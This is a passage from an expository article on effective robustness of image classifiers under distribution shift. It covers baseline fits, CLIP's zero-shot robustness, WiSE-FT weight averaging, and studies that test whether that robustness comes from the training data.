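The line predicts 63.1%. If the model scores 70%, its ρ is 6.9 points. The same baseline predicts 67.9% for model A and 81.4% for model B, and their ρ values are +7.1 and −5.4 points, respectively.

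The size of the drop would be a poor substitute for ρ, because it varies with ImageNet accuracy even among models with the same ρ. On this baseline, a standard model with 60% accuracy on ImageNet drops by 13.4 points and one with 90% drops by 8.6, though both have a ρ of 0. Some studies report the share of ImageNet accuracy that a model keeps, but this also varies, from 78% for a standard model at 60% to 87% for one at 85%.

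The invented numbers are close to real ones. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues fitted a line with a slope of 0.9225 and an intercept of −0.4896 to Recht and colleagues' ImageNetV2 results. For a model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet, that line predicts 64.0% on ImageNetV2.

A high ρ does not make a model useful, because a technique can raise ρ while lowering accuracy everywhere. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy when a technique turns a model f into f′:

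τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Here are three invented ways of changing the model at 76%, with the same baseline as before:

| Version of the model | ImageNet | Shifted set | Predicted by the line | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 0 | – |
| More robust | 76 | 70.0 | 63.1 | +6.9 | +6.9 |
| More accurate | 85 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 0 | +11.2 |
| Less accurate | 60 | 55.0 | 46.6 | +8.4 | −8.1 |

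The less accurate version has the highest ρ but is worse than the original on both test sets, which is why Taori and colleagues ask for both measures to be positive. The more accurate version has a ρ of 0 and the best score on the shifted set, so it is the best choice for someone who only cares about those images. Researchers can use ρ to check whether a technique does anything that an ordinary improvement on ImageNet would not.

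### What robustness techniques achieved

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, 86 of which used a technique meant to make them robust. Some were trained on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes computed to make a model fail. Others were trained on distorted copies of photographs or used a modified network. Another 30 were trained on far more data than ImageNet-1k contains.

The researchers called a shift natural if the test images were unmodified and synthetic if someone had altered existing images to test robustness, for example by adding noise or blur. On the natural shifts, most techniques gave little or no effective robustness. Among the models more accurate than ResNet-50, the main exceptions had extra training data, and even that did not always help:

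| Model | Extra training data | ρ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Images from 11,000 ImageNet classes | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt models | 1 billion Instagram images | +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | 300 million images from JFT, a Google-internal collection | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million JFT images | −0.23 |

NoisyStudent, which was trained on hundreds of millions of extra images, dropped 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, about an eighth less than the 8.6 points the line predicted. ResNet-101 was trained on the same images and did no better than the line predicted, so the amount of data cannot fully explain NoisyStudent's smaller drop.

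Taori and colleagues also trained models on less data, using between a half and a thirty-second of ImageNet's training images, or only 125 to 500 of its classes. This changed the models' accuracy but not ρ. The result fits the theory of the straight line, in which a model leaves the line only if it has learned something about the shift, which it can't learn from more images of the same kind. However, all these training sets were smaller than ImageNet, and the researchers note that extra data might affect ρ only beyond that size.

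On video, adversarially trained models had high ρ without any benefit. In one test, a model had to classify the worst of about 20 neighbouring frames correctly, and the baseline came from its accuracy on the central frame. Adversarially trained models had an average ρ of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust, but the ResNet-50 versions had an average τ of −8.5 and −0.7. The adversarially trained models got more of the worst frames right than their accuracy on central frames predicted, but ordinary models still got more right.

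Robustness techniques did better on ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that distort training images, gave a ρ of 11.2 points. One adversarially trained model had a ρ of 22.7 and a τ of 5.7, so it passed both tests. These methods may make models rely less on fine texture, which paintings and sculptures often lack. The evidence that robustness techniques barely help is therefore much stronger for new photographs than for other kinds of picture.

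### Synthetic corruptions as a substitute for new photographs

Synthetic tests are attractive because blurring 50,000 images takes an afternoon, while collecting and checking new photographs takes months. They would be a good substitute if models that withstand blur and noise were also more accurate on new photographs than their ImageNet accuracy predicts.

Taori and colleagues checked this by calculating effective robustness for both kinds of shift. Across the models with robustness techniques or extra data, the correlation between ρ on image corruptions and ρ on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24, so a straight line would account for about 6% of the variation. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Many models had learned to handle the synthetic changes, but this was almost no help in predicting how they would do on ImageNetV2.

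Averaging over many corruptions could hide a few useful ones. Brightness changes and Gaussian blur did correlate better with the natural shifts, so they can be reasonable warning signs, but models trained on them gained no substantial effective robustness on new photographs.

Corruptions may be better at finding vulnerable images than at finding robust models. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, studied 44 classifiers on ImageNet pictures that people had printed or shown on a screen and then photographed. For each model, they took the images it had originally classified correctly, made 18 corrupted versions of each, and ranked the images by the average probability the model gave the correct class.

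In mild conditions, the riskiest 20% of images contained 67% of the failures on screen photographs and 45% of those on prints. When images were ranked by the model's confidence in the original image instead, the riskiest 20% contained 58% and 36%. The gain depended on each image's own response to the corruptions, since swapping scores between images of the same class made the ranking much worse. In the harshest print conditions, the ranking was little better than chance. When Wei and colleagues used the same kind of data to predict whole models' performance, the benefit depended on what they predicted and on the simpler method used for comparison.

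### CLIP leaves the line

CLIP produced much larger gains. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) compared the best zero-shot CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy.

| Test set | ResNet-101 (%) | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 5.8 |
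| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | 74.4 |

Comparing models with the same ImageNet accuracy controls for that accuracy, as the fitted line does. If ResNet-101 is a typical standard model, CLIP's lead over it on each test set is roughly CLIP's effective robustness. On ImageNetV2, the line from Andreassen and colleagues predicts 64.2% accuracy for both models, which gives ResNet-101 a ρ of 0.1 and CLIP a ρ of 5.9. CLIP's value is nearly three times the highest among the extra-data models listed above.

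CLIP's lead over ResNet-101 varies widely by test set. It is small on ImageNetV2, which imitates ImageNet, and very large on sketches and renditions. The 74-point lead on ImageNet-A overstates CLIP's advantage, because that set consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified, and ResNet-101 is a deeper version of ResNet-50. On ObjectNet, 2.3 points of CLIP's score come from using that dataset's own class names, which a classifier with 1,000 fixed outputs cannot do.

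Across seven natural distribution shifts, zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted datasets. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) later found in *Interpreting CLIP* that zero-shot models with five network designs and six sets of training data also had high effective robustness, so the result does not depend on one unusual model. CLIP's robustness depends largely on the images it trained on.

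CLIP's advantage is mainly on natural shifts, such as new kinds of picture. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, measured the share of ImageNet accuracy that models kept under different shifts. CLIP ViT-L/14 kept 93.8% under natural shifts but only 67.6% under artificial ones such as blur, noise and JPEG compression. NoisyStudent, which trained without captions, kept 80.7% under natural shifts and 81.9% under artificial ones. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also found that CLIP generally did not improve on standard models outside the natural shifts. Older techniques helped mainly with corruptions, so robustness to one kind of shift does not imply robustness to the other.

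Even among the natural shifts, the 2024 benchmark had one exception, ImageNetV2, where CLIP models had better effective robustness than standard models but not better relative robustness. CLIP models do only slightly better on ImageNetV2 than their ImageNet accuracy predicts, so a standard model with higher ImageNet accuracy can still beat them. PNASNet, for example, has no special robustness, but its ImageNet accuracy is 82.9%, and it gets 72.2% on ImageNetV2 compared with CLIP's 70.1%.

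### Training on ImageNet erodes the advantage

Radford and colleagues then trained a linear probe on CLIP's features using ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, which they equate with about three years of progress. Average accuracy on the seven shifted sets fell slightly. CLIP lost most on renditions (4.7 points) and ObjectNet (3.8), and less on sketches (2.8) and ImageNet-A (1.9).

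ImageNetV2 was the only set where accuracy clearly rose, by 5.8 points, but effective robustness fell there too. A standard model that improves from 76.2% to 85.4% on ImageNet would be expected to gain 11.6 points on ImageNetV2. CLIP gained half of that, so its effective robustness ρ fell from 5.9 points to 0.1. The adapted model therefore has positive relative robustness compared with its zero-shot version, but almost no effective robustness.

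OpenAI's announcement of CLIP compares a model trained on ImageNet to a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past papers. Training on ImageNet rewards any pattern that helps on ImageNet, including patterns that hold nowhere else, and a zero-shot model has had no chance to learn those. This explanation is plausible, but Radford and colleagues were more cautious in their paper, where they said they had no confident answer on whether such patterns explained the gain.

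When Radford and colleagues trained the probe on increasing numbers of images per class, from 1 to 128, its effective robustness gradually decreased as its ImageNet accuracy rose. With 16 images per class, the probe matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less accurate under the distribution shifts.

Andreassen and colleagues tracked this process in networks pretrained on JFT, a dataset of labelled images without captions. They fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet and measured accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted images after every pass through the data. Effective robustness rose at first, peaked partway through and then shrank. By the end, it had vanished on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. While it shrank, accuracy on the shifted images kept improving, but more slowly than the line predicts from the gains on ImageNet. Networks that started from random weights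 never rose noticeably above the line.

Comparisons of individual predictions suggest that models with high effective robustness make different mistakes from standard models. Largely the same images are hard for all standard models, so a more accurate model gets most of the images right that a weaker one does, plus some harder ones. This is close to what would happen if each image had one difficulty and each model one skill, which would produce a straight line. Models with high effective robustness, however, get many images right that more accurate models get wrong. In the test set, 4.8% of the images were misclassified by every standard model, but the best JFT model at its peak got 237 of these right, about a tenth. By the end of fine-tuning, that model's pattern of successes and mistakes looked much like that of standard models.

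Andreassen and colleagues tested whether networks lose effective robustness during fine-tuning because they forget what they learned before. When they fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the training limited the fall to 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness on new CIFAR-10-style images. Keeping the original class list and changing the order of easy and hard examples did not help either.

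The loss also depends on settings that barely affect ImageNet accuracy. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned one CLIP model with two learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step. The two versions differed in accuracy by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by up to 8 points under the shifts. People usually choose such settings by ImageNet accuracy, which would not have reliably revealed the larger difference.

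Lighter training was not safer in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), which compared seven ways of adapting models to six kinds of image, including quick drawings and infographics. On kinds of image they weren't adapted to, models had the lowest average accuracy with a linear probe, at 61%, and the highest with full fine-tuning, at 73%. Models adapted to realistic images, the kind closest to their pretraining data, also did worse on other kinds than models adapted to infographics or drawings. These results probably differ from those for CLIP because fine-tuning can add useful variety when the new images are unlike the old ones. The study reports plain accuracies without a baseline, so they do not show whether effective robustness rose.

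### Averaging the weights before and after

Wortsman and colleagues found a simple way to keep some of the advantage. They fine-tune the model as usual, then take a weighted average of every weight before and after:

θ(α) = (1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ₁

Here θ₀ is the zero-shot model's weights, θ₁ is the fine-tuned model's weights, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If a weight is 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after, then α = 0.5 gives 0.4. The result is a single network of the same size, so it takes no more compute to run. The method is called WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning.

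The table gives their results for CLIP ViT-L/14. The average covers ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. The values of ρ are calculated with the line from Andreassen and colleagues.

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) | Average of five shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | +5.8 | 73.4 |
| Linear classifier fitted to ImageNet | 85.2 | 75.8 | +0.3 | 72.6 |
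| All weights fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | −0.1 | 68.6 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 79.5 | +1.8 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning all the weights did the most damage, for example lowering accuracy on ImageNet-A from 77.7% to 65.4%. The averaged model is more accurate than both the zero-shot and the fully fine-tuned model on ImageNet and on all five shifts. But by the stricter standard of effective robustness, it recovers only about a third of what fine-tuning lost on ImageNetV2. The averaged model is the better one to use, but zero-shot CLIP still exceeds the accuracy predicted from its ImageNet score by a much larger margin.

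It is surprising that averaging works at all, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually gives a model no better than an untrained one. Here, fine-tuning started from the zero-shot weights and seems to have stayed in a region where every point on the straight line between the two models is accurate. Wortsman and colleagues observed this accuracy along the line but left open why it occurs.

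The method is easier to understand when only a linear classifier is fine-tuned, because averaging the weights then gives the same result as averaging the two models' class scores. The fine-tuned classifier tends to have a wider margin between its top two scores on ImageNet, while the zero-shot classifier has the wider margin under the shifts. When the two disagree, the averaged prediction tends to match the one with the wider margin. On all the shifts except ImageNetV2, it matched the zero-shot classifier in more of these disagreements than it matched the fine-tuned one.

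The method also worked for BASIC-L, an image–text model larger than CLIP. Compared with fine-tuning alone, averaging its zero-shot and fine-tuned weights equally raised mean accuracy on the five shifts by over 7 points and ImageNet accuracy by 0.4 points. The method needs a starting model that can attempt the task without fine-tuning, but that model need not be good at it. On two datasets of satellite and wildlife images, zero-shot CLIP scored under 30%, and averaging was still more accurate under the shift than fine-tuning alone.

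*TRACER* (2026) describes fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet and testing it on these five sets as now standard practice, and it covers several descendants of WiSE-FT. One of them, DaWin, chooses α for each image based on how uncertain the models are. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) combines weight averaging with a penalty during fine-tuning and reports better accuracy on both ImageNet-style and shifted data than with either alone. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) tests its training method together with weight averaging. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same average to language models that solve mathematics problems.

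### Current models

*DINOv3* (2025) introduces the self-supervised model of that name and compares it with other recent image encoders. Each has a linear probe trained on ImageNet, so these are adapted models, not zero-shot ones. PE, SigLIP 2, AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP were trained on images with text, and the two DINO models on images alone. The paper does not report effective robustness for ImageNet, so the ρ column again uses the line from Andreassen and colleagues.

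| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ρ on ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE | 89.3 | 81.6 | +0.3 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.6 | +0.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | +1.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 |
| AIMv2 | 87.9 | 79.5 | +0.3 | 82.3 | 67.1 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 | 79.3 | +0.1 | 85.2 | 64.0 | 81.6 | 71.9 |
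| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | +1.1 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 |

On ImageNetV2, these models score on or slightly above the line fitted to Recht and colleagues' 2019 results. With 10,000 test images, the margin of error is about 0.8 points, and only the two DINO models exceed the line by more than that, though not by much. The best model used to fit the line had 82.9% accuracy on ImageNet, so applying it here requires extrapolation. Even so, its predictions for this new generation of models are off by less than 1.5 points.

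Models with similar ImageNet accuracy can differ widely on the other test sets. DINOv3 is half a point ahead of AIMv2 on ImageNet but 10 points ahead on ObjectNet. A straight line through both models on logit axes would have a slope of about 11, compared with 0.92 for ImageNetV2, so at least one of them must be far from any ordinary trend. This comparison is approximate because ObjectNet covers only 113 of ImageNet's classes. AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP tie on ImageNet but differ by 7.1 points on ImageNet-A.

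DINOv3 also shows that a model can do well on these sets without training on captions. It comes within about a point of PE on renditions, sketches and ObjectNet, and beats SigLIP 2 on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

Among these models, one that handles synthetic corruptions better can still do worse on natural shifts. On a standard measure of error under corruptions such as blur and noise, DINOv2 scores 24.1 and SigLIP 2 scores 30.0 (lower is better). But SigLIP 2 is 12.2 points more accurate than DINOv2 on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

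*DINOv3* reports effective robustness for object detection, where a model must both locate each object with a box and name it. The test set, COCO-O, contains the object classes of the detection benchmark COCO under six kinds of shift. A detector built on DINOv3 has an effective robustness of 36.8 points, against 34.7 for the best earlier system. These values are much larger than the 1 or 2 points on ImageNetV2 because the baseline is so low. The published figures imply that an ordinary detector should keep only about 45% of its COCO score. Values of ρ can therefore be compared between models on one test set, but not between test sets with different baselines.

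## Whether CLIP's advantage is robustness or familiarity with the test images

Models trained on ImageNet have seen very few drawings, so ImageNet-Sketch is new to them. CLIP learned from images on the web, where drawings are common. If CLIP beats the trend on sketches, it may be better at recognising objects in unfamiliar kinds of picture, or it may have seen many sketches in training, and measuring effective robustness doesn't show which.

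The comparison is also weak because it places every model by its ImageNet accuracy, but only some of the models were trained on ImageNet. A model trained on other images may score lower on ImageNet than its general ability warrants, and the trend then predicts too low a score for it on the shifted images.

### Testing the possible causes one at a time

CLIP differs from standard classifiers in several ways. It learns from captions instead of class labels. Its contrastive training objective brings matching images and captions together and separates the rest. It also trains on about 300 times as many images as ImageNet-1k contains, and they come from different sources. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

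To isolate the effect of captions, the researchers needed images with both a label and a caption. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so they traced images back to the site and recovered their titles, descriptions and tags. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 of ImageNet's training images, and the text contains the class name for 94% of them. The researchers trained one model on the captions, as in CLIP, and another with the same image network on the labels. On most shifted test sets, both kinds of model followed the same trend, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from the text network of OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

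These models were weak, though. The best model trained only on the Flickr text scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. At such low scores, a difference in robustness to sketches would be hard to see.

A second experiment used data that does give CLIP effective robustness. YFCC-15M contains about 15 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. Fang and colleagues took a network trained on these images, without the text, using SimCLR, a self-supervised method that matches altered copies of the same picture. They then labeled the 11.4% of images whose text named exactly one ImageNet class and fine-tuned the network on those. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. CLIP, trained on all the images and captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, although the SimCLR network had used captions only for labels.

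The contrastive objective did not explain CLIP's advantage either, since models trained on ImageNet with SimCLR and related methods gained little or no effective robustness. The prompts, which are phrases such as "a photo of a dog" that CLIP compares with an image, also did not explain it. Across more than a hundred prompt variations, some with random words around the class name, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses also raises effective robustness while lowering accuracy.

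Fang and colleagues relied on earlier work to assess the effect of data size. In one of those studies, Taori and colleagues found that training on random subsets of the data changed accuracy but not effective robustness.

The remaining possible explanation is the source of the training images. Fang and colleagues conclude that a more diverse training distribution is the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Their experiments show that changing the source changes effective robustness, but they did not vary diversity by itself. They would have found the same result if robustness depended instead on how closely the training images resembled the test sets.

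### A baseline with two in-distribution test sets

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) reported in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that whether CLIP looks robust also depends on which test set counts as in-distribution. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. Among models with similar ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models did better on ImageNetV2, except at the lowest accuracies. They then made another in-distribution test set from held-out YFCC images, which they labelled automatically from the captions. Among models with similar accuracy on that set, the ImageNet models mostly did better on ImageNetV2.

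Models do worse on images unlike those they trained on, so each group looks more robust when the predictor is accuracy on the other group's data. The same reversal occurs between classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and classifiers trained on ImageNet, even though neither group trained on captions.

Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from both in-distribution accuracies at once. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on the second set, the baseline is

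β(x, y) = expit(w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b)

Here expit turns a logit back into an accuracy, and the constants w₁, w₂ and b come from fitting a plane to the results of many models. Effective robustness is still the actual accuracy minus the predicted accuracy.

In an invented example, w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 0.6 and b = −0.2, and two models both score 70% on ImageNet. The first was trained on ImageNet and scores 40% on held-out images from the web dataset LAION. The second was trained on LAION and scores 60% on those images. The plane predicts 49.5% on the shifted set for the first model and 61.5% for the second. If both predictions are right, the second model has 12 points of effective robustness when measured against a line fitted to ImageNet models, but none when measured against the plane.

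They fitted both kinds of baseline to 107 models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million LAION images, or on mixtures of the two. The table shows the average effective robustness of the 14 models trained on LAION alone, and how well each baseline fits all 107 models.

| Shifted test set | ρ, ImageNet only (points) | ρ, both sets (points) | r², ImageNet only | r², both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | +1.4 | 0.0 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
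| ImageNet-R | +9.5 | −0.7 | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +8.7 | −1.1 | 0.281 | 0.937 |
| ObjectNet | +4.2 | +1.8 | 0.849 | 0.906 |

A value of 0 here means that a model is typical of all 107 models, rather than of the ImageNet models alone. When the baseline uses only ImageNet accuracy, the LAION models average 6.0 points above it and the ImageNet models 5.1 points below it. When it uses both accuracies, each group averages almost exactly 0. In a similar comparison with YFCC, the average for CLIP models fell from 2.6 points to 0.8.

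Some of this improvement was inevitable, because a plane always fits at least as well as a line and the second accuracy helps distinguish LAION models from ImageNet models. Publicly released CLIP models trained on LAION are a better test, since they were not used in the fit. Their average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, but they kept 7.5 points on ImageNet-R, so the plane does not explain all of their advantage.

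The meaning of this result is less clear. LAION contains drawings and paintings, so the held-out LAION images presumably do too, and accuracy on them partly measures skill with such pictures. Controlling for that accuracy therefore removes some of the ability that ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch test. Although the plane explains the LAION models' advantage on sketches by their training data, they are still about 16 points more accurate on sketches than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy.

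The method also needs test images from every model's training distribution, so it cannot be applied directly to OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is private.

### Removing the closest matches

A more direct test of familiarity is to remove the familiar images and train again. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this with LAION in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They measured how similar two images were by the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. CLIP was clearly more accurate on familiar images, classifying 35% of sketches correctly when LAION contained nothing similar and up to 69% when it contained a near-duplicate. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have a near-duplicate in LAION, while 0.04% have one in ImageNet's training set.

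ImageNet models have also seen some images similar to the test images, so the researchers did not remove every similar image from LAION. For each test image, they found the closest match in ImageNet's training set, then deleted any of the 200 million LAION images they started with that were closer to the test image than that match. They also added ImageNet's training images with simple captions, so that each test image's closest match was the same distance away in both training sets. They then trained CLIP from scratch on the resulting dataset.

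| Test sets used for the deletions | Images deleted (millions) | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 45.1 |
| All six test sets | 12.4 | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

Based on the trend among ImageNet models, a model with this ImageNet accuracy would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. Deleting the training images that most closely matched the sketches reduced CLIP's lead over that prediction from about 36 points to 31. For ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, fewer than 300,000 images per test set were close enough to delete, and accuracy barely changed. The researchers conclude that close matches contribute to CLIP's performance but are not the main factor.

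However, their procedure deletes individual training images, not every image of the same kind. If the test set contains a sketch of a dog, the procedure removes similar sketches of dogs, but CLIP can still learn from sketches of other things.

### Removing drawings altogether

The follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), removed drawings as a category. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. A photograph with a light filter keeps its fine texture and counts as natural, while a sketch or painting with flat, simplified texture counts as a rendition. They trained classifiers on these labels and set them strictly enough that about 98% of the images assigned to each category belonged there. From 200 million LAION images, they collected 57 million classified as natural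 into LAION-Natural and 16 million classified as renditions into LAION-Rendition. They left out the rest.

They also cleaned the test sets, because ImageNet-R, for example, contained a fair number of images that were not renditions. They trained the same CLIP design on different sets of 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, five of natural images and seven of renditions.

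| Training images | Natural test sets (%) | Rendition test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

When renditions were removed from the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images rose slightly. The 17.8% accuracy on renditions may still be too high, because a 2% error rate would leave about a million images in LAION-Natural that are not natural.

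Training on more photographs did not close the gap. On most rendition test sets, models trained only on natural images had about 40% of the accuracy of models trained on random samples, whether the training sets had 4 million images or 57 million. This result also supports Fang and colleagues' finding about data size, using training sets much larger than ImageNet.

The two studies seem to contradict each other because they removed different images from the training data. The 2023 study's most heavily pruned training set still contained over ten million renditions. Together, the results suggest that CLIP can learn from sketches of some objects to recognise sketches of others, but is much worse at generalising from photographs to sketches. The first ability is a real form of generalisation, but ImageNet models have had little chance to show it because they were trained on so few sketches.

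The studies agree about photographs. CLIP trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A as CLIP trained on ordinary LAION images, so seeing drawings does not explain its advantage there. The advantage might still come from familiarity with similar photographs. LAION's photographs may include more odd angles and cluttered rooms than ImageNet's, and a classifier that detects drawings would not remove those.

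### New distortions for models trained on the web

Synthetic tests have the same problem. ImageNet-C, long the standard one, adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts to ImageNet's validation images. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of these corruptions and easily found images that looked like the test images. A model trained on LAION may do well on ImageNet-C because its training data included similar images.

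LAION-C uses six distortions that should be rare even on the web. The researchers chose them from a larger pool, keeping those that models did not handle easily and that tested a useful ability, such as recognising a partly hidden object. Each distortion has five strengths, and the researchers set the strongest so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer could only guess. To check that the images were new, they used FID, a statistic that measures the distance between sets of embeddings. The FID between LAION and LAION-C was about 70, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

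The task is to sort images into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so random guessing is right about 6% of the time. Nineteen people did the same task in a laboratory, seeing each image for 2.5 seconds. For each distortion, the table gives the highest score among the models whose results the paper lists and the highest score among the people.

| Distortion | What it does to the image | Best model (%) | Best person (%) |
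|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| Glitched | Shifts parts sideways and misaligns the colours | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it in short coloured lines | 58.2 | 55.3 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern | 98.6 | 63.4 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with circles, squares and stars | 81.0 | 40.4 |
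| Stickers | Covers it with small patches of other images | 53.4 | 35.7 |

Across all six distortions, the best single model averaged 67.5% and the average person scored 47.0%. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, averaged 54.1%. Some web-trained models can therefore handle distortions they have probably never seen, which is hard to explain by familiarity.

The models may not be recognising the objects in the way people do, though. Li and colleagues compared their mistakes using

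κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of images that a model and a person both get right or both get wrong, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 would mean that they fail on exactly the same images. The measured values were no higher than about 0.45. At the strongest setting, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and the researchers suspect that some models identify it from what is left of the background.

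ImageNet accuracy predicts LAION-C scores well across a wide range of models. For the 16 classifiers with both scores listed, the Pearson correlation is about 0.95, and each additional point on ImageNet goes with about 3.7 points on LAION-C. But two mid-sized vision transformers with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 85.4% and 85.5%, score 36.4% and 47.1% on LAION-C. The lower-scoring one began as a CLIP model trained on LAION. Two other factors may partly explain its lower score: it divides images into coarser patches, and it was fine-tuned on ImageNet, which tends to erode CLIP's advantage. Still, this pair gives no sign that CLIP training helps with unfamiliar distortions.

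### Backgrounds that mislead CLIP

The natural test sets discussed so far all start from ImageNet. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, instead built a test set around CLIP's mistakes. They were looking for spurious correlations, where a feature accompanies a label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, such as snow behind polar bears.

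CounterAnimal contains about 13,000 iNaturalist photographs of 45 animals, with backgrounds labelled by hand. For each animal, the easy group shows it against the background where one CLIP model was most accurate, and the hard group shows it against the background where that model was least accurate. Animals were included only if the two accuracies differed by more than 5 points. For example, the model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass.

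Here, ImageNet models come out ahead. The table pairs each CLIP model with an ImageNet model of similar accuracy on the easy group.

| Model | Training data | Easy group (%) | Hard group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's private data | 85.4 | 70.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion images | 87.6 | 77.0 |
| ConvNeXt-S | ImageNet | 88.3 | 80.0 |
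| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, a carefully filtered web dataset | 89.3 | 79.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 |

On the hard group, CLIP is 4.7 points behind in the first pair, 3.0 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Drops were generally smaller with larger CLIP models and better-filtered data, but more data alone did not reliably reduce them.

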